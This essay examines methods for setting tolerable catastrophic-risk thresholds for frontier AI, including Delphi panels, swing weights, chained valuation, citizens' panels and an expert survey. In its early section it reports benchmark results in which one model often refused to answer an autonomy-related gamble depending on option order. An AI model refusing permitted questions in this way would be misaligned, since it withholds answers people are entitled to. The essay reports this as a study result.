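Language models are cheap and quick, and can answer the same question thousands of times, so other organisations will probably follow SaferAI in putting them on panels. Experiments can partly show how steady their answers would be. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the response format, and measured the sure amount at which each model switched between the gamble and the sure amount.

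These changes typically moved the switching point by less than 0.2 tokens for three leading models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its switching point moved by about 1 token when the order of the options was reversed, and by about 1.5 when all the sure amounts were shown together instead of one at a time.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steady because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. Rewording the question doesn't change the result of that calculation. But this stability is not evidence of good judgment about catastrophe. A model that only compares expected deaths would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths, whereas the Dutch nuclear limits are deliberately much stricter for large accidents.

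The models' choices also changed with the context. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral about risk to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10 percent to 24 percent. Kimi K3 switched to the sure option at 7.8 tokens when choosing for a person, compared with 9.6 when choosing for itself. Greater caution in these cases may be reasonable, but an organiser can therefore change a model's answer by describing the beneficiary or the stakes differently.

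Replacing a model with its successor could also change a panel's answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, where a risk-neutral model would switch on this scale. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. In a scenario about an AI system's own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

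All these gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how models handle a probability of 1 in 10,000. They also concern which risks models choose to take, not how accurately models estimate risks. Models would need to pass the same kind of test as human experts to serve as forecasters. Cooke's method would be hard to apply because a model may have seen the answers to the test questions during training, so an organiser would have to use questions about events that had not yet happened.

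Ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten experts either. The runs share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Models from different companies may share mistakes too, since much of their training data overlaps. A company that used its own model to judge the risk of releasing that model would also have a conflict of interest.

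A safer use of models is to test the questionnaire before people see it. Mikaelson and colleagues tried 68 variations of a single prompt, far more than a human panel would tolerate. An organiser could do the same with a draft question about AI risk and look for wordings that produce very different answers. People may be sensitive to different wordings than models are, so the organiser would still need to split a human panel at random and give each group a different version.

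## Eliciting a tolerance instead of a probability

Cooke's method, SHELF and the usual form of Delphi assume that experts are estimating a quantity that has a true value. If a panel estimates how many cyberattacks will use AI next year, somebody can eventually count the attacks. A tolerance is a value judgment, so there is nothing comparable to check it against.

Cooke's method therefore can't score tolerances for accuracy. An analyst could weight directors by their forecasting skill, but good forecasters have no special claim to decide how much danger other people should live with. Cooke's method can also give a poorly calibrated expert a weight of zero, which on a committee about acceptable risk would amount to taking away a member's vote. SHELF's impartial observer has a similar problem, because two equally rational and impartial observers could still disagree if one cared more about patients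 who need new medicines now and the other about future generations.

The average of two probability estimates may be closer to the truth than either. But if one director would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean of 1 in 10,000 is only a compromise between them.

A fixed procedure can still make each person's answers more consistent, record their reasons, and make them more likely to answer the same way again. It can also separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. For example, a director may accept more risk because they expect AI to cure several diseases within five years. The company can give that forecast to a SHELF or Cooke panel and leave the committee to decide what the cures would be worth.

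### Trade-off questions and swing weights

Decision analysts have methods for eliciting values. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the best-known approach, multi-attribute utility, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst asks how much of one good thing a person would give up to get more of another, and builds a formula from the answers. Analysts often ask more questions than the formula needs, so that they can find contradictions and let the person reconsider.

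Swing weighting is a quicker version. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's release plans carry an annual risk of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and a delay between zero and 12 months. A director imagines a plan with the highest risk and the longest delay, and says which they would improve first. They choose the risk, so cutting it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 gets 100 points, and they give 25 points to removing the delay. Avoiding a year's delay is then worth a quarter as much as that reduction in risk, so the director would accept an extra annual risk of about 1 in 4,000 to avoid it.

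The weights make sense only for those ranges. If the riskiest plan carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead, the possible reduction would be 11 times smaller, and a consistent director would give more points to the delay. A director who still answered 100 and 25 would accept an added risk of only about 1 in 44,000 to avoid the same delay. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when the ranges change. Gregory Fischer (1995) found that weights followed the ranges better when the questions made people trade one range against another.

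Trade-off questions also have a weakness. Asking for the number that would make two plans equally good is the matching task from the road-safety problem, in which people gave lives less weight than they did when choosing. The analyst can instead offer a series of choices to narrow down the point at which the person switches. Raphael Bostic, Richard Herrnstein and Duncan Luce (1990) tried this with bets and found fewer preference reversals than when people named a price directly.

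Ziosi and colleagues write that the suitability of multi-criteria methods for frontier AI is largely untested. For ordinary business uses of language models, *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving stakeholders hypothetical trade-offs between accuracy and errors, then fitting a utility function to their answers. The paper leaves the exact method open and notes that little has been written on measuring tolerance for AI risk.

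### Chained questions

Economists who value safety in money have tried to make the questions easier. In *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, Beattie, Covey and colleagues let people discuss safety issues before asking what they would pay for safer roads, but the answers still showed the insensitivity to quantity described earlier. In the second part of that work, Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998) therefore split the question into steps, so that nobody had to price a tiny chance of death.

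Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, tested this chained method on British parents. Parents first said how much they would pay to avoid an injury that was otherwise certain, such as one causing four months of severe pain and permanent pain in the hip. They then imagined that they would die without treatment and had two treatments to choose from. Treatment A would leave them with the injury and carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Treatment B would restore them to full health but carried a higher risk, *π*, which the interviewer varied until the parent found the two equally good. If *W* is the sum they would pay to avoid the injury, the value of a statistical life is

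*W × (1 − 0.001)/(π − 0.001)*

The median parent would pay £5,000 to avoid the hip injury, and the median *π* was 25 in 1,000. Together these answers give about £208,000.

Balmford and colleagues first showed why direct questions are a problem. They asked 99 students what they would pay to remove a risk of losing £75. The students offered £6.21 on average when the risk was given as "1/10" and £14.49 when it was given as "100/1,000". They also offered more to avoid a stomach bug or temporary blindness when the risk was given out of 1,000.

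The chained questions worked better in some respects. In a study of 300 parents, between 13 and 61 percent said they would pay nothing for a small reduction in the risk of death, depending on the question, while only about 1 percent would pay nothing to avoid an injury to themselves that was otherwise certain. The values calculated from two injuries did not differ significantly, but the answers varied so widely that the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the median for one injury was nearly twice the median for the other. For the hip injury, the mean was £11.4 million and the median £268,000, so the result depended far more on which average was used than on which injury.

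A larger study of 996 parents added another link to the chain, from a temporary illness to a permanent one and then to death. The extra link should not have changed the result, but Balmford and colleagues report anomalies and conclude that nobody has yet refined a robust method. The method multiplies the answers together, so their errors multiply too. If people exaggerate by a factor of two at each of three links, the result is eight times too high.

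An AI company could build a similar chain. Its directors might say that they would accept a six-month delay to prevent an otherwise certain cyberattack, and that the attack would be as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. It follows that they would wait six months to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. Each of these questions is easier to answer than a direct question about their tolerance, but the directors should also answer the direct question to check the chain.

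### The policy Delphi and citizens' panels

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which informed people want different things. Participants anonymously rate proposals, for example by how desirable and feasible they are, and give their reasons. The organiser passes the ratings and the best opposing arguments back to the group, who then rate the proposals again. The aim is to map the disagreement, so the organiser does not treat a narrower spread as success. On AI risk, this might show that two people who name very different limits agree about the danger but disagree about whether a company is responsible for what its rivals do.

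No well-known experiment has tested whether a policy Delphi reduces framing effects or preference reversals. A policy Delphi could expose a framing effect if the organiser gave different participants different wordings. But participants see what the majority thinks, so they may conform as members of an ordinary Delphi panel do.

Citizens' panels include people who bear the risk but do not work in the industry. Organisers choose members at random to reflect the wider population, give them evidence and time to question experts, and ask them to deliberate. Such discussion can reduce framing effects. James Druckman (2004) gave people the disease problem and similar choices, and found that the effect of wording shrank or disappeared when they talked with others who had read the opposite version. Discussion among people who had all read the same version helped less, which fits what Banuri and colleagues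 found with their pairs of economists. A panel is therefore better protected against framing effects if its organisers give different wordings to different members.

An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that positions people reach through deliberation are less likely to change quickly. That would make stated tolerances more stable over time, although deliberation can also polarise a group. The results also depend on the organisers' questions, and *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (2025) reports that public officials find it hard to word questions that draw usable answers from large-scale deliberation.

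### A protocol for a committee

A committee could combine several of these methods and measure how much its members' answers vary. Suppose a company asks five people how much risk they would accept of a new model causing a catastrophe that kills at least a million people. The figures in this example are invented.

Before answering, each member reads the same sheet about the model's expected benefits and what rivals are doing, so that all three questions rest on the same facts. The sheet assumes the same benefits every year, so each year of risk brings a year of benefits. It does not give the estimated risk of any model awaiting release, so nobody can choose a limit to make sure that model is released.

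The members then answer three questions privately, in random order:

- **Direct question.** What is the highest probability of such a catastrophe that you would accept over ten years?
- **Comparison.** Other causes already create a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster this large each year. How much could the model add, as a percentage of that risk?
- **Delay.** A version with almost no risk will be ready in a year. Would you release the current model now if its risk over that year were 1 in 100? What if it were 1 in 10,000? The facilitator continues until the member's answer switches.

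An analyst converts each answer to an annual probability. An answer of 1 in 1,000 over ten years becomes about 1 in 10,000 a year, and so does an answer of 1 percent of the existing risk. The analyst then plots the results on a logarithmic scale.

| Member | Direct question | Comparison | Delay | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 10 |
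| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| E | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

The committee's median tolerance differs a hundredfold between methods. A model with an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000 would pass under the tolerance from the delay question but fail under the tolerances from the other two.

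The facilitator next shows each member where their answers would lead to conflicting decisions. Member C learns that they would release a model with a risk of 1 in 5,000 to avoid a year's wait, but would refuse one with a risk of 1 in 500,000 when comparing it with other disasters. C might realise that 0.01 percent had just looked suitably small. E might say that the delay question made them think about patients who would go without treatment, and decide whether those patients should count for more in their other answers too. Each member writes down their reasons and privately gives one final tolerance. Anyone who stands by conflicting answers can say so, and the facilitator records the conflict instead of making them choose one number.

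Six weeks later, the members do the exercise again. This time the questions give the chance that no catastrophe happens, and describe the harm from waiting as deaths instead of lives saved. The facts on the sheet have not changed.

| Member | Final answer, first session | Final answer, six weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 times stricter |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | None |
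| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times looser |
| D | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 times looser |
| E | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1.7 times stricter |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 times stricter |

No accepted standard exists for how much change is too much, so the committee should choose one before it starts. It could reasonably call a member's tolerance stable if their final answers stay within a factor of three, or about half a step on the logarithmic scale, and the committee's tolerance stable if the median stays within a factor of two. By that standard, every member's tolerance except C's is stable, and so is the committee's. The two sessions would give different verdicts only for models with an estimated risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the company could agree in advance to apply the stricter figure.

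The threefold standard is demanding. More than a third of the hypothetical directors described earlier would miss it even with a retest correlation of 0.85. The analyst should also check the direction of the changes. If all five members had become more lenient, the new wording would be a likely cause even if each had moved only slightly, because five changes would all go the same way by chance only one time in 16.

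Members with stable answers can still disagree with each other. In the second session, B is a hundred times stricter than C, and the committee has to settle that difference through its voting rule. Members may also look stable because they remember their earlier answers. A tougher test would be to recruit a second committee in the same way and start its delay question at a different probability. If the two committees reached very different limits, the starting number probably set the level of those limits, as it did for prices in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues. No AI company or regulator appears to have published an exercise of this kind.

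### Proposals for setting AI tolerances

SaferAI has argued for stating the tolerance first. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about its framework, describes a conversation its staff have often had about whether a company's protections are good enough. One person objects that a scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts its probability at about 5 percent and, when pressed, finds that acceptable because not acting seems at least as risky. Part of their disagreement was about how much risk to accept, though they had seemed to be arguing about capabilities and protections.

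Like Koessler and colleagues, SaferAI would derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance. It would pair each threshold with the level of protection needed to keep risk within that tolerance once a model reaches the threshold. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were poor but improved because publishing them invited scrutiny. That precedent supports publishing estimates of *p*, but it gives less guidance on choosing *t*, which scrutiny cannot correct in the same way.

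*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. A committee that wanted to be especially strict about very large accidents, as the Dutch nuclear limits are, would have to build that strictness into the tiers.

Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. A regulator could try the same with AI, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and a ratio based on accidents that kill hundreds may be a poor guide to an accident that kills millions.

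*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who recommended specific thresholds for intolerable risk in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It calls for thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty, and for companies, governments, academics and civil society to deliberate over them. A margin of safety could also cover instability in the tolerance itself, as when the invented committee adopts the stricter of its two medians.

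*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject. Researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 experts in 2024, and 166 responded, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers asked how people should set thresholds, not how much risk is acceptable.

| Statement | Average rating |
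|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should rest on thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| They should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| They should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
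| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The experts gave almost equal support to three ways of justifying a limit, although the three could produce very different numbers. They also disagreed about SaferAI's central idea, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree with it, averaging 0.70, while those in the private sector were neutral, at −0.08.

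Wording can hide disagreement even among specialists. The experts strongly agreed, with an average of 1.47, that thresholds should be "future-proof". Schuett and colleagues meant that people should update thresholds often, but acknowledge that the term could also mean thresholds that hold up as technology changes. Someone who wanted thresholds to stay fixed and someone who wanted them revised every year could both have agreed. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked the experts whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they are.

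### Who should decide

Companies currently choose most of the limits. The experts in the survey disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies should choose them alone (an average score of −1.43). They also leaned against leaving the choice to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

Companies know their models best and can act quickly when something changes. These are good reasons to have them supply estimates, but not to let them decide how much danger everyone else should accept. They also profit from a lenient answer, and conflicts of interest were among the experts' strongest concerns (1.54). Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where the manufacturer is not the sole judge of what is safe enough.

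Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate choice. But regulators would need a lot of technical information from companies to check compliance. They might also copy a number from another industry, as many regulators have done.

Supporters of public involvement argue that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it. The experts supported input from the people most affected (1.04) more than input from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that either group had the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection is stronger for estimating a risk than for deciding whether to accept it. A citizens' panel does not need to know how to break a model's safeguards to say whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is worth a year of faster medical research. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management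 favours technical practices that suit large companies and their experts, and a committee drawn only from safety staff could have the same bias.

Attempts to consult the public have so far not asked for a tolerance. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), six of them then discussed the results with OpenAI, which had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and said it had considered the findings. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes many such early efforts as "nice to have" and easy to separate from important decisions.

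The most defensible arrangement would give each group the task it is best suited to. Companies and independent experts would estimate the risks and benefits, a citizens' panel would say what trade-offs it could accept and why, and a regulator would set the numerical tolerance and be accountable for it. The regulator could depart from the panel's view but would have to explain why publicly.

### Whether precise numbers invite gaming

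A precise limit gives companies a target. The experts agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a company might use a few optimistic assumptions to lower its estimate from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,000, and so meet the limit without making anything safer.

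Vague limits do not remove this temptation. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" need not adjust its estimates, because it can decide afterwards that they were acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies can also game categories by arguing that a system belongs in a less regulated class. With a numerical limit, anyone who can inspect the estimate can at least see the adjustment.

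Some safeguards make it harder to adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify it, or that companies use more outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps of a scenario. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge only whether the model helps people come up with a plan, and another only whether it helps them obtain materials. No single assessor would then know which answer would bring the total under the limit.

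The invented committee did not see any model's estimated risk, because the estimate could have influenced the tolerances members stated. Members can also exaggerate to move the group's limit toward the one they want. If B had answered 1 in a billion in the second session instead of 1 in 100,000, a geometric mean would have made the committee's limit about six times stricter, but the median would not have changed.
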